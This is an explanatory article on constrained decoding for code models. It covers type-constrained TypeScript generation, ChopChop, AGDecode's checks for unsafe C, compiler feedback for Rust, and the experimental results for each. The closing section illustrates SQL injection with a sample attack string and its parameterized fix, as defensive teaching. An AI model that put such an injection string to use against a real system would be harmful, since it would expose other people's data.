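In one of their examples, a model has to write a function that decides whether a text is a whole number. It has reached this point:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number(text)` converts the text to a number, so `num` has type number. `parseInt` converts a string to a whole number, so its first argument must be a string.

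The TypeScript compiler rejects this text because a closing bracket and a closing brace are missing. It rejects every unfinished program, even one that needs only a final brace. Adding the missing brackets automatically doesn't help, because the result would contain `parseInt(num)`, which is a type error. The model could still avoid that error by continuing with `.toString()` to convert the number to a string.

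A compiler determines whether a text is a well-typed program. Constrained decoding needs to know whether a text can still become one. Mündler and colleagues call the component that decides this a completion engine. If L is the set of well-typed programs and s is the text so far, the engine accepts s exactly when some further text s′, possibly empty, exists such that s followed by s′ is in L. For the example, an engine that knows the type rules gives these verdicts:

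| Next text | Consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | The call to `parseInt` has no closing bracket | Block |
| `ber` | The argument becomes `number`, which is not a declared name | Block |
| `()` | The program calls `num`, which is not a function | Block |
| `)` | `parseInt` receives a number | Block |
| `, 10)` | `parseInt` receives a number | Block |
| `.toString()` | `parseInt` receives a string | Allow |

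An engine that checks only the grammar would block the semicolon and allow everything else. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the experiment, wrote `, 10)`. With the type rules enforced, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

### The sample-and-check loop

The system chooses each token as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
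2. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities.
3. The completion engine checks the text so far with this token added. If the token is the marker that ends the output, the engine instead checks that the program is complete and well typed.
4. If the check succeeds, the system appends the token and returns to step 1, or stops if the token was the end marker.
5. If the check fails, the system sets the token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they again add up to 1, and returns to step 2.

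Suppose that after `parseInt(num` the model gives a comma a probability of 60%, a closing bracket 25%, a full stop 10% and all other tokens combined 5%. The system draws the comma and the engine rejects it. The closing bracket then rises to 25/40, or 62.5%, and the full stop to 25%. If the system draws the bracket next, the engine rejects that too, and the full stop rises to 67%. The model runs only once, because steps 2 to 5 reuse its probabilities.

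The loop can't get stuck. The engine has accepted the text so far, so at least one completion exists, and the vocabulary contains every common character as its own token, so at least one token must pass. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a program that reaches the end marker is always well typed.

SIMPL and Synquid can keep a partial program that has no correct completion, but they must never discard one that has. Constrained decoding has only one partial program and never deletes a token, so it cannot recover from a dead end. The engine must therefore reject every dead end, even if it also rejects some text that could have led to a well-typed program. Montana's table also ruled out dead ends, but for evolved trees, which have far fewer possibilities than a TypeScript program.

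Checking one token at a time also changes which programs the model writes. Suppose 90% of a model's programs begin one way and only 1% of those are well typed, while the other 10% begin differently and are all well typed. Only about 8% of the well-typed programs then begin the first way. The loop still starts 90% of its programs that way, because their first tokens pass the check. It then has to steer nearly all of them towards endings the model would almost never have written.

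### From number to string

The engine reads the program character by character with a prefix automaton. An automaton moves from state to state as it reads a text, and accepts the text if it finishes in an accepting state. A prefix automaton is one in which every state can lead to an accepting state, so any text it can read is the beginning of some acceptable program. Because the engine reads characters instead of tokens, it works with models that have different vocabularies.

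Each state records which part of the grammar the automaton is in, which names the program has declared and with what types, and which type the current expression must have. The automaton can be in several states at once. For example, if a program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, then after reading `x` the automaton keeps states for both variables. The engine blocks a token if reading it would leave no states.

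After `parseInt(num`, the automaton is reading an expression of type number where it needs a string. It must decide whether any operation, or series of operations, leads from one type to the other. Mündler and colleagues treat this as a search through a graph whose nodes are types and whose arrows are operations:

```
number  --- .toString --->  () => string  --- () --->  string
```

Adding a number to a number gives another number, which brings the search no closer to a string. The search marks every type it has visited to avoid going in circles. Accessing the member `toString` gives a function of type `() => string`, which takes no arguments and returns a string when called. Since a string is reachable this way, the engine allows the model to write the full stop. It then allows only member names from which a string is still reachable, and after `.toString` it blocks the closing bracket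 until the model has written the call.

The graph is infinite because every value in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. From number, the search could go on to a function that returns a number, then to a function that returns such a function, and so on. The search therefore skips types more complex than both its start and its goal, unless they contain a basic type it has not yet explored. Any route it finds is valid, because the system could fill in missing arguments with constants. However, the search may miss a route, and the engine then blocks a correct program.

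Other rules use information the automaton has already collected. For example, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function for the largest divisor of n with a loop that counts down from n − 1 and returns the first divisor. If n is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns nothing, which violates its declared return type. The engine blocked the closing brace until the model added another statement. The model wrote `return 1;`, though the type rules would also have accepted `return 7;`.

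### The experiment

The engine has about 11,000 lines of Python, while the official TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines. Mündler and colleagues covered only a core subset of the language, including arrays, loops and common built-in functions. The subset leaves out user-defined types and calls to functions that appear further down in the file. It is also stricter than TypeScript in some places, since it requires a type for every parameter of a named function.

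The experiments covered six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The tasks came from two collections of short programming problems with tests, HumanEval (159 problems) and MBPP (384 problems). In synthesis, the model wrote a function from a description. In translation, it converted a Python function to TypeScript. In repair, it received one of the 540 programs from the synthesis runs that had failed to compile, together with the error message.

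These are the results for synthesis on HumanEval, where each model wrote 636 programs, four for each problem:

| Model | Compile errors, unconstrained | Compile errors, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
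| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Averaged over the models, type checking during generation reduced compile errors in synthesis by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect syntax checker would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%. The number of correct programs rose far less, in relative terms by 3.5% in synthesis, 5.0% in translation and 37.0% in repair. The synthesis gain is about two percentage points.

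### Why correctness rose so little

Without the constraint, Qwen2.5 32B got about 130 of 636 programs wrong, but only 17 of these had a compile error. Correcting all 17 would have raised the success rate only from 79.6% to 82.3%. With the constraint, the rate reached 81.8%, close to that maximum.

Gemma 2 2B made more compile errors, 103 in total, and the constraint removed 59 of them. Only about seven of those 59 programs then passed the tests. A small model that gets the types wrong has often got the algorithm wrong too, and type constraints don't fix the algorithm. Type constraints therefore have the most errors to remove in weak models, where removing an error is least likely to produce a correct program. Strong models rarely make type errors, though their programs that contain one are often otherwise correct.

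Repair gained most because every task started from a program that didn't compile. The 37% is a relative increase, which makes the gain look larger than it is because success rates started low. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from repairing 11.6% of the HumanEval programs correctly to 20.9%, a 79% increase. The average gain over all models was seven to eight percentage points.

### Running time and runaway programs

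Constrained synthesis took an average of 39.1% longer on HumanEval and 52.1% longer on MBPP. The increase is moderate because the engine rarely has to reject a token. With Gemma 2 2B, it accepted the first token drawn 99.4% of the time. Earlier constrained decoding systems checked every token in the vocabulary at each step and then drew from those that passed. Because this engine is slow, that approach exceeded the five-minute limit on every task.

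Some compile errors remained because the engine guarantees that a program is well-typed only if the model finishes it, and the model didn't finish some programs. In one case, CodeLlama 34B wrote `l[i]` for a number in a list and was about to call `.sort`, which numbers don't have. The engine blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString`, then kept chaining calls such as `.slice`, `.concat`, `.split`, `.reverse` and `.join` until it reached the output limit. Each call was legal, but the model never returned to the task.

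### Leaving the constraint on

Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only to tasks where the model's unconstrained program had failed to compile, in order to imitate an engine that supports the whole language. This limits the evaluation in an important way. The constraint could never spoil a program that already compiled, and the model got a second attempt at exactly the tasks it had failed. Some of those second attempts might have compiled without the constraint too.

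Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same engine and the same six models with the constraint switched on for every program. They ran each HumanEval problem ten times, at each of three levels of randomness. These are the results at the lowest level:

| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
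|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

The constraint made all six models worse at solving the tasks, and in four cases it even lowered the share of programs that compiled. Most of the constrained programs that failed to compile had hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

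The engine rejects some valid programs because it covers only part of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues tested it on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the official compiler accepted. The engine rejected 982 of them, or 23%. In one case, the task was to count even and odd palindromes, and the unconstrained model called a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down, which TypeScript allows. With the constraint, the engine blocked the name after `is` because no such function existed yet. The model could continue only with a built-in function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program was well typed but wrong. In other cases, being blocked in this way led the model to repeat itself endlessly.

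The two experiments are consistent, and together they suggest using an incomplete engine only after a compilation has failed, when there is no working program for it to break.

Biagiola and colleagues also tried to adapt the models to the engine by training two of them further with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each program the engine accepted and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B then solved 77.6% of the tasks under the constraint, up from 72.3%, but it still solved more, 82.0%, without it. Gemma 2 2B scored about the same with and without the constraint, mainly because its unconstrained score had fallen from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward depended only on types, so the training did not favor correct algorithms.

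A further experiment used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which a complete syntax checker is easy to build. The complete checker raised the share of cases in which Gemma 2 2B produced exactly the right file from 31.3% to 48.1%, while the much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B stayed at 62.5%. The researchers then forbade the space before the equals sign. This excludes no content, because `a= 1` means the same as `a = 1`, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and most of its attempts ran out of time. The harm from a missing feature therefore depends on how often the model uses it, and a rule that looks trivial to a language designer can do great harm.

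Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, base their constraints on this observation. Their method collects programs written by one model, groups the failures by compiler error, and has a larger model write a short Python function that recognizes each kind of failure early. Such a filter is allowed to reject valid programs if the model rarely writes them. For example, one filter for Qwen2.5 14B blocks assignments to variables declared constant. On TypeScript, the filters caught 99.3% of the faulty programs by Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 4.0% of those by Gemma 3 12B, whose mistakes didn't fall into patterns that the method could learn.

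### How often the models of 2026 fail to compile

The six models in the TypeScript experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B already made few compile errors on short problems. Newer models make almost none on some tasks in common languages. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of programming contests in C++, found that the strongest closed models, such as GPT-5, failed mostly because their programs gave wrong answers or ran too slowly. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested models on kernels, small programs for graphics processors. All of GPT-5.5's kernels compiled and 91.1% were correct, compared with 99.6% and 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Only 60.9% of the weakest model's kernels compiled.

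Longer tasks leave more room for errors that cross file boundaries. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), models had to develop software projects from one version to the next. Even among strong models, the share of failures due to build errors varied widely. It was 4% for Claude Opus 4.7 (5 of 136) and 26% for GPT-5.4 (55 of 214).

Rare languages are harder for models because they were trained on less code in them. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that 21% of GPT-4o's (2024) programs failed to compile in both Haskell and OCaml, compared with 10% in Scala and 6% in Java. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5, wrote programs for industrial controllers. Without any help, 9.7% of the programs failed to compile, and another 10.4% compiled but behaved wrongly.

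The best models no longer show the gap on small puzzles. The blog post *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap* tested models on puzzles in twelve languages, including Haskell, OCaml, Elm and ReScript, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved all 120 on the first try. An agent that can run the compiler and the tests can also write large programs in a young language. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more than 10,000 lines of MoonBit that passed all 8,221 tests for HTML5. It passed only 60.2% of the tests on another task, based on the JavaScript standard.

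Type errors make up a smaller share of compile errors in some languages than in TypeScript. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 52,669 programs that failed to compile, most of them written by older and smaller models. Mismatched types made up about 43% of the errors in Java and Rust. In C++, 57% of the errors came from a missing import, the line at the top of a file that makes a library available. Constrained decoding handles missing imports badly because an engine can block a name that the program has not imported, but by then the model has already written the part of the file where the import belongs.

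### Rust, and errors that lie further back

The highest rates of compilation failure in 2026 come from Rust, whose compiler also checks how a program uses memory. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the TypeScript engine, tested models on two kinds of task where Rust errors are frequent: translating C libraries into Rust, and using recently changed library functions for which the models' training data was out of date. Claude Opus 4.8's code failed to compile on about 52% of each kind of task, and GPT 5.3 Codex's on 46% of the translations and 65% of the tasks with changed libraries. These rates are a poor guide to everyday Rust, since the tasks were picked for their difficulty.

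They looked for a different approach because constrained decoding works poorly for Rust. In one example, a program makes `tag` refer to the first part of a message, removes that part from the message, and then uses `tag`. Rust forbids this because `tag` still refers to text that the program has just changed. The error becomes unavoidable when the model writes `tag.` on the fourth line, but the fix is to copy the text on the second line. A constrained decoder would block the full stop without changing the second line, so the model would have to continue with something improbable, such as the name of a function that begins with "tag".

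Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead turn each partial program into a complete one that the ordinary compiler can check. They close open brackets and fill in missing code with placeholders that fit any type. In `parseInt(num`, for example, they replace the unfinished argument `num` with a placeholder before closing the bracket. If the compiler finds an error, the system stops the model, shows it the partial program with the error message, and lets it start again. The tool that fills the gaps has about 5,000 lines, compared with more than 600,000 in the compiler parts of the Rust project.

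The method is meant to accept every partial program that has a valid completion, and its designers proved that it does so for a small Rust-like language. It may also temporarily accept a partial program that has no valid completion. In constrained decoding, this would leave the model unable to finish a valid program, but here it only delays the error message. The method also works with commercial models, whose providers usually return the chosen tokens but not the full list of probabilities that the sample-and-check loop needs.

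The table gives the results for translation from C to Rust. In the middle columns, the model received the compiler's messages after finishing its code and could try again. In the last columns, it also received them while writing.

| Model | Compile errors, no feedback | Correct, no feedback | Compile errors, feedback afterwards | Correct, feedback afterwards | Compile errors, feedback while writing | Correct, feedback while writing |
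|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 32.0% | 7.5% | 61.0% | 2.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 46.1% | 35.5% | 3.9% | 61.0% | 1.8% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 23.7% | 14.0% | 50.4% | 10.5% | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.8% | 23.7% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 11.0% | 53.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary compiler messages, sent after the model finished a file. They nearly doubled the share of correct translations by Opus 4.8, because the model knew what was wrong and could rewrite any part of the program. Sending messages while the model was still writing added about one percentage point for the two strongest models and 14 points for Kimi K2.7 Code. It also saved time, because the system didn't wait for the rest of a file that could no longer compile. Across all models and tasks, feedback on finished files made generation 283% slower than no feedback, and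 adding feedback during writing reduced the slowdown to 170%.

Type-constrained decoding therefore offers little to a strong model that can run a compiler. It remains useful for small models that run without compiler feedback, provided that someone builds an engine that covers nearly all the code the model would write. A provider could also build it into a commercial model, as some have done with constraints that guarantee output in a given data format. Type constraints could remove the most errors in rare languages, but each language needs its own engine, and none exists for Rust.

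Even with feedback during writing, about 35% of Opus 4.8's translations compiled but failed their tests. No type checker could have blocked those programs, though other constraints on the next token can prevent some faults that types miss, such as unsafe memory access in C.

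## Beyond types: ruling out unsafe C during generation

In C, a line can be well typed and still crash the program. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, begin with this unfinished function:

```
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

The function `malloc` reserves memory and returns its address, or a null pointer if no memory is available. The last line writes to that address without checking for null, and divides by `num`, which may be 0. Later code cannot fix either fault, because it would run only after the faulty line.

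*DeepGuard* (2026) gives an example of a language model writing unsafe C. The model allocates memory for a record `p` and immediately writes `p->status = 0;`, which fails if `p` is null. A constrained decoder could block the `->`, but by then the model has already written `p`, and the usual repair, `if (p == NULL)`, has to come before it. The model could still write `p && (p->status = 0);`, which is safe and legal, but few programmers would write it.

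### The programs that can still follow

The completion engine for TypeScript enforces only type constraints. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a framework in which users can program other constraints. The text written so far, s, represents the set T(s) of syntax trees of all complete programs that begin with s. For a property φ, the decoder must decide whether ∃t ∈ T(s). φ(t), that is, whether at least one of these programs has the property. Researchers in program synthesis call this problem realizability. SIMPL, for example, discards a partial program when its analysis shows that no completion has the required property. ChopChop checks realizability for each token that the model proposes.

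Suppose the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has written `1+2`. ChopChop divides the possible programs into three groups:

| Programs that begin with `1+2` | Those with only odd numbers | Those that also have an even total |
|---|---|---|
| `1+2` itself | None | None |
| 1 plus a longer number that starts with 2 | `1+21`, `1+23`, `1+221`, … | All of these |
| Longer sums that start in either way | `1+21+1`, `1+21+1+1`, … | `1+21+1+1`, … |

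The model may therefore continue with another digit but not with `+`, because every program that begins with `1+2+` contains the even number 2.

These sets are infinite, so ChopChop stores each one as a finite description that refers to itself, such as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". The user writes functions called pruners, which remove from a description any programs that lack the property. The pruner for odd numbers, for example, changes the pattern for a number so that it must end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and applies itself to the parts of every sum. If a pruner returns to a description it is already processing, it links to the earlier result instead of starting again. ChopChop then checks whether the remaining set is empty. It first assumes that every part is empty, then repeatedly marks as non-empty any part it can build from non-empty ones, much as Montana's table was used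 to find which types a tree could supply.

Realizability is undecidable in general, so a pruner may have to approximate. No finite description of this kind can capture exactly the set of well-typed programs, even for very simple typed languages. Nagy and colleagues' pruner for TypeScript therefore keeps every well-typed program in the supported subset, along with some ill-typed ones. Mündler and colleagues' engine instead blocks some well-typed programs but never lets the model into a dead end. ChopChop can let the model into a dead end, but it never returns an ill-typed program because it also checks the finished text.

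### Equivalence and type safety in practice

Nagy and colleagues tested two constraints. In the equivalence tasks, the model had to rewrite an expression in a small functional language without changing its value. ChopChop uses the original expression and rewrite rules such as x + y = y + x to build a compact store of equal expressions, then restricts the model to programs in that store. For example, CodeLlama 7B had to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale`. With only the grammar enforced, its program defined `start_scaled` and `end_scaled` and returned their difference without adding `start`. The equivalence constraint would have prevented the model from ending the program there.

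The type-safety tasks were 72 TypeScript problems, and a program succeeded if it compiled. Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters attempted every task at five levels of randomness. For equivalence, there were ten tasks and two versions of the prompt, one of which told the model to put markers around its code. The table adds up the successes:

| Constraint | Equivalent, plain prompt (150 runs) | Equivalent, prompt with markers (150 runs) | TypeScript compiled (1,080 runs) |
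|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 0 | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop | 118 | 124 | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues' engine | – | – | 1,035 |

The two zeros for the plain prompt make the task look harder than it is, because the models often surrounded their code with explanations or wrote in another language. Enforcing the grammar hardly helped, since an English sentence such as "Here is an equivalent refactored version" parses as a series of function calls in the target language. The successes with ChopChop can include unchanged copies of the original expression, which count as equivalent to it, so the figures don't show how often the models improved the code.

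On TypeScript, enforcing the grammar alone was worse than no constraint, because the grammar covers only part of the language and blocked features that the compiler would have accepted. Mündler and colleagues' engine did better than ChopChop because it covers more of TypeScript. Nagy and colleagues did not test whether the compiled programs did what the request asked.

The checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token for CodeLlama 13B on TypeScript. The model needs about 81 milliseconds to generate a token, so they more than doubled the running time.

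Some errors became visible too late to repair. In one program, written with only the grammar enforced, CodeLlama 7B declared `divisors` as a constant and later tried to reduce it inside a loop. ChopChop would accept the declaration and block the later assignment, but the model cannot go back and change the declaration. Nagy and colleagues report that models in this position typically cannot recover. At best they write legal but useless text, such as spaces and comments, and at worst they write deeply nested arithmetic that slows the checker until time runs out.

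### From types to values

Whether `*x = 16 / num` is safe depends on the values of `x` and `num`, and on the checks the program has made before that line. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's descriptions are poorly suited to checking this, because tracking exact values would take a separate symbol for every value of every variable. A 32-bit integer can take about 4.3 billion values.

This argument is weaker for coarser facts. Nagy and colleagues point out that their framework can handle a finite set of facts, such as "odd" and "even". "Null" and "not null" are also a finite set. Maghera and colleagues did not run ChopChop on their C tasks, so nobody knows how well a version that tracks null pointers would do on them.

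Their own system, AGDecode, uses attribute grammars, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1968. Every node of a syntax tree carries values called attributes, and each grammar rule defines how to compute them. Some attributes pass information up the tree, such as the type of an expression, and others pass it down, such as the list of variables declared so far.

AGDecode extends these rules to trees with holes. Suppose the model has written `str foo =` in a toy language. The hole after the equals sign could hold a string, a whole number, a decimal number, a variable or a sum, but `str` requires a string. Only a string constant fits, because the program has not declared any variables and the language has no addition of strings. The system therefore blocks `5` and allows `"bar"`. After `"bar"` it blocks `+`, because the result could no longer be a string.

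For C, the attributes also include the values of variables and the conditions under which execution reaches each point. The rule for division computes the left operand v₁ and the right operand v₂, sets the result to v₁ ÷ v₂, and requires v₂ ≠ 0. AGDecode translates these rules into constrained Horn clauses, which have the form "if these facts hold, then this one holds too", and passes them to the SMT solver Z3, which has an engine for recursive clauses of this kind.

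The solver must decide whether the text written so far can be completed so that no execution breaks a rule. The problem has the same form as Peleg's formula for program synthesis, ∃p ∀x, except that p must begin with that text. In `foo`, no such completion exists by the time the model finishes the faulty line, at the latest, because the execution in which `malloc` failed has already broken a rule. If the model had first written `if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;`, only executions with a valid pointer and a nonzero divisor would reach the line, and the solver could accept it.

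The rules apply only to code that can run, so a function can satisfy them by never reaching its unsafe lines. Maghera and colleagues give a sample function meant to contain all three errors they study. It sets `a` to 0, returns if `a < 1`, and otherwise writes through an uninitialized pointer and divides by `a`. The function always returns before the write and the division, so an exact checker should accept it. A model could likewise make any function safe by returning on the first line.

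### When the solver answers "unknown"

Maghera and colleagues prove that AGDecode blocks exactly the right tokens if the solver always gives a correct answer. In practice, this condition doesn't always hold, because the solver sometimes returns "unknown" or exceeds its time limit.

In conservative mode, the system rejects the token. Every accepted prefix then has a proof, but the system also blocks good code when the solver times out. If this happened for every possible next token, the model could not continue, even though a valid program existed.

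In speculative mode, the system accepts the token and queries the solver again after the next one. Each query covers the whole text so far, so a later "yes" also clears the tokens accepted without proof. A later "no" is harder to use, because any token since the last "yes" could be the cause. A full implementation would go back and replace one of them, but the prototype cannot. A program that ends before the solver has cleared all its tokens has no guarantee.

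Waiting often helps, because a half-written expression can be harder to analyze than a finished one. After `arr[i`, for example, the index could be `i`, `i + 1`, `i * 2` or a longer name that starts with `i`, and the solver has to consider all such expressions. Once the model finishes the statement, only one is left. The time a check takes therefore depends mainly on what is still undecided, not on program length. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly infeasible, but that checking at the end of each statement can work.

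### What the C experiment measured

No widely used collection of C tasks suited the experiment, so Maghera and colleagues converted C++ versions of the HumanEval problems, replacing each list with a pointer and a length. They kept 77 of the 161 problems, focusing on pointers and leaving out problems that used decimal numbers. CodeLlama 13B, a 2023 model, wrote the programs at three levels of randomness. The system ran in speculative mode with a limit of five seconds per question and checked for null pointers, division by zero and uninitialized variables.

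| Solver's answer | Share of questions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No valid completion exists | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 s |
| A valid completion exists | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 s |
| No answer in time | 22–25% | 5 s |

Rejections were almost instant, while acceptances took a second or two. Speculative mode accepts a token after either of the last two outcomes, so 35% to 45% of accepted tokens had no proof at the time. Conservative mode would have blocked all of these. Timeouts alone added about two seconds per accepted token on average.

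Maghera and colleagues don't report how many programs the model finished, how many passed their tests, or how many errors the same model made without the constraint. The totals correspond to about 29 accepted tokens per task and setting, which is too few for most complete functions, so either many runs stopped early or the figures don't cover every token.

The evidence that the constraint works consists of examples. In one, the model began a function with `assert(arr);`, which stops the program if `arr` is null, and later wrote `arr[` to read an element. When Maghera and colleagues removed the assertion, the system blocked the bracket. This shows that the system can connect a check with a use many lines later. But the prompt had told the model to check its pointers, so the constraint may not be why the model wrote the assertion.

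C's notation also affects whether the model can recover. If the system blocks the bracket in `if (arr[0]`, the model can continue with `if (arr == NULL)`. In `*arr`, the star comes first, so the model must then read through some pointer. If no pointer is known to be safe, the model is stuck, and Maghera and colleagues found that this happened in almost all such cases.

### Constraints that reject too much

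Conservative mode is an incomplete constraint, meaning that it blocks some valid programs. In *Language Models Need Some Space*, a student paper at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Cesario (2026) argues that a constraint should still exclude every invalid program, but finds that overly strict constraints can make a model much worse at following the user's request. Cesario attributes this to a mismatch between the language the model has learned and the narrower language the constraint allows.

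Cesario also worked on the larger study by Biagiola and colleagues, in which the TypeScript engine lowered the share of correct programs. That study tested the explanation by measuring the probability the model assigned to each finished program. At the lowest level of randomness, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones on 22% of the tasks and more probable on only 2%. The probabilities hardly differed on tasks that the smallest model solved both with and without the constraint, and the other models gave similar results. The failures were therefore concentrated where the constraint had pushed the model into code it would rarely write.

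Not every excluded feature has this effect. In the TOML experiment, banning the space before an equals sign ruined one model's output, but banning comments or dotted keys, such as `a.b.c`, made practically no difference to any model.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces, token by token, how a constraint can lead a model to the wrong function. In version 2.0 of the Python library PyTorch, the function `matrix_rank` is available only as `linalg.matrix_rank`. After `torch.`, a model gave the old name a probability of 57.44% and the new one 19.21%. `matrix_power`, which does something else, had 0.20%. A constraint that allows only existing functions can't block the token `matrix`, because `matrix_power` also begins with it. Once the model had written `matrix_`, it gave 99.59% to `rank`, which the constraint blocked, and most of the remaining probability went to `power`. The constraint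 therefore raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%.

AdapTrack addresses this by letting the decoder backtrack. When the constraint blocks `rank`, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of `matrix` as 0.55% instead of 60.46%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.91%, and otherwise deletes it and chooses a different token. With type constraints, this raised the share of correct programs by up to 7.84% on HumanEval and 6.42% on MBPP, compared with ordinary constrained decoding. Backtracking lets the model use its second choice, but it does not recover valid programs that the constraint excludes. AGDecode could also use backtracking to recover from tokens that it accepted without proof.

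Cesario instead proposes reducing the number of ways to write the same program, by cleaning the training data, redesigning the programming language or changing the model's architecture. If all the training programs followed one style, for example, the model would learn fewer habits that the constraint has to block. A language designed for checking can also make the constraint less restrictive. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that can still produce every semantically correct program in sLua, a typed variant of Lua.

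Biagiola and colleagues trained the model to fit the constraint, which raised the share of HumanEval programs generated without the constraint that the TypeScript engine accepted from 72% to 92%. After this training, Qwen2.5 32B solved 76.3% of MBPP tasks with the constraint, up from 70.1%, but 80.1% without it. Such training would probably be harder for AGDecode in conservative mode, because whether that mode blocks a token also depends on how long the solver takes.

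### Errors outside the guarantee

AGDecode checks for three kinds of error and has no full model of memory, so it can't rule out reading past the end of an array or using memory after the program has released it. The function with `assert(arr)` reads past the end of the array when the array is empty. Its loops run while a counter is below `arr_size - 1`, and `arr_size` is an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative. When `arr_size` is 0, the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,295, so the loops start. AGDecode accepted this code because `arr` is not null. The assertion also gives no protection if the program is compiled with assertions switched off.

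Rust's compiler checks for many memory errors, including the use of freed memory. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues apply these checks during generation by filling the gaps in a partial program with two kinds of placeholder. One kind stands for a value of any type and leaves the memory checks on. The other ends execution at that point, so the compiler does not report conflicts that the missing code might still resolve. For example, an unfinished loop may have moved a value out of a variable that a later line will refill.

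A program can also be safe without doing its job, like a function that returns on its first line. ChopChop's equivalence constraint covers what a program computes, but it needs a correct program to start from. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) proposes checking partial code against a postcondition and an invariant (a condition that must keep holding while the program runs), but somebody has to write both.

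Finally, the constraints work only for the part of a language that their designers have described. ChopChop's subset of TypeScript was large enough for 72 of 809 tasks. AGDecode covers a large subset of C, but Maghera and colleagues warn that it is easy to make mistakes when writing the rules by hand. Their machine-checked proofs cover the framework, so a wrong rule for C would still let unsafe programs through. Vulnerability detectors that examine finished programs can look for more kinds of error, because they don't have to reason about code that the model has yet to write.

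## A vulnerability detector as a training reward

A detector that examines finished programs can't block tokens during generation, but a training procedure can use its output as a reward. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) used a compiler's static checks in this way. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to security flaws with ReaL, a system that combines a vulnerability detector with unit tests.

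### Following user input to the database

Suppose a hotel's website calls this Python function with whatever a visitor typed into a form:

```
def bookings(cur, guest):
    query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE guest = '" + guest + "'"
    cur.execute(query)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

When a visitor types `Smith`, the database receives a command ending in `WHERE guest = 'Smith'`. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes that ending to `WHERE guest = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the visitor gets everybody's bookings. This attack is called SQL injection, after the database language SQL. Unit tests with ordinary names would pass, and the function is well typed because it only joins strings.

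The usual repair keeps the command fixed and sends the name separately, with `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE guest = ?", (guest,))`. The database then searches for a guest whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1`.

ReaL's detector uses information-flow analysis to distinguish the two versions. It treats user input as a source and database calls as sinks, and searches for a path from a source to a sink on which nothing makes the data safe. The search doesn't depend on what the data contains. In the original version, `guest` is a source, the next line copies it into `query`, and the following line passes `query` to the sink, so the detector reports a defect. In the repaired version, the command contains no user input.

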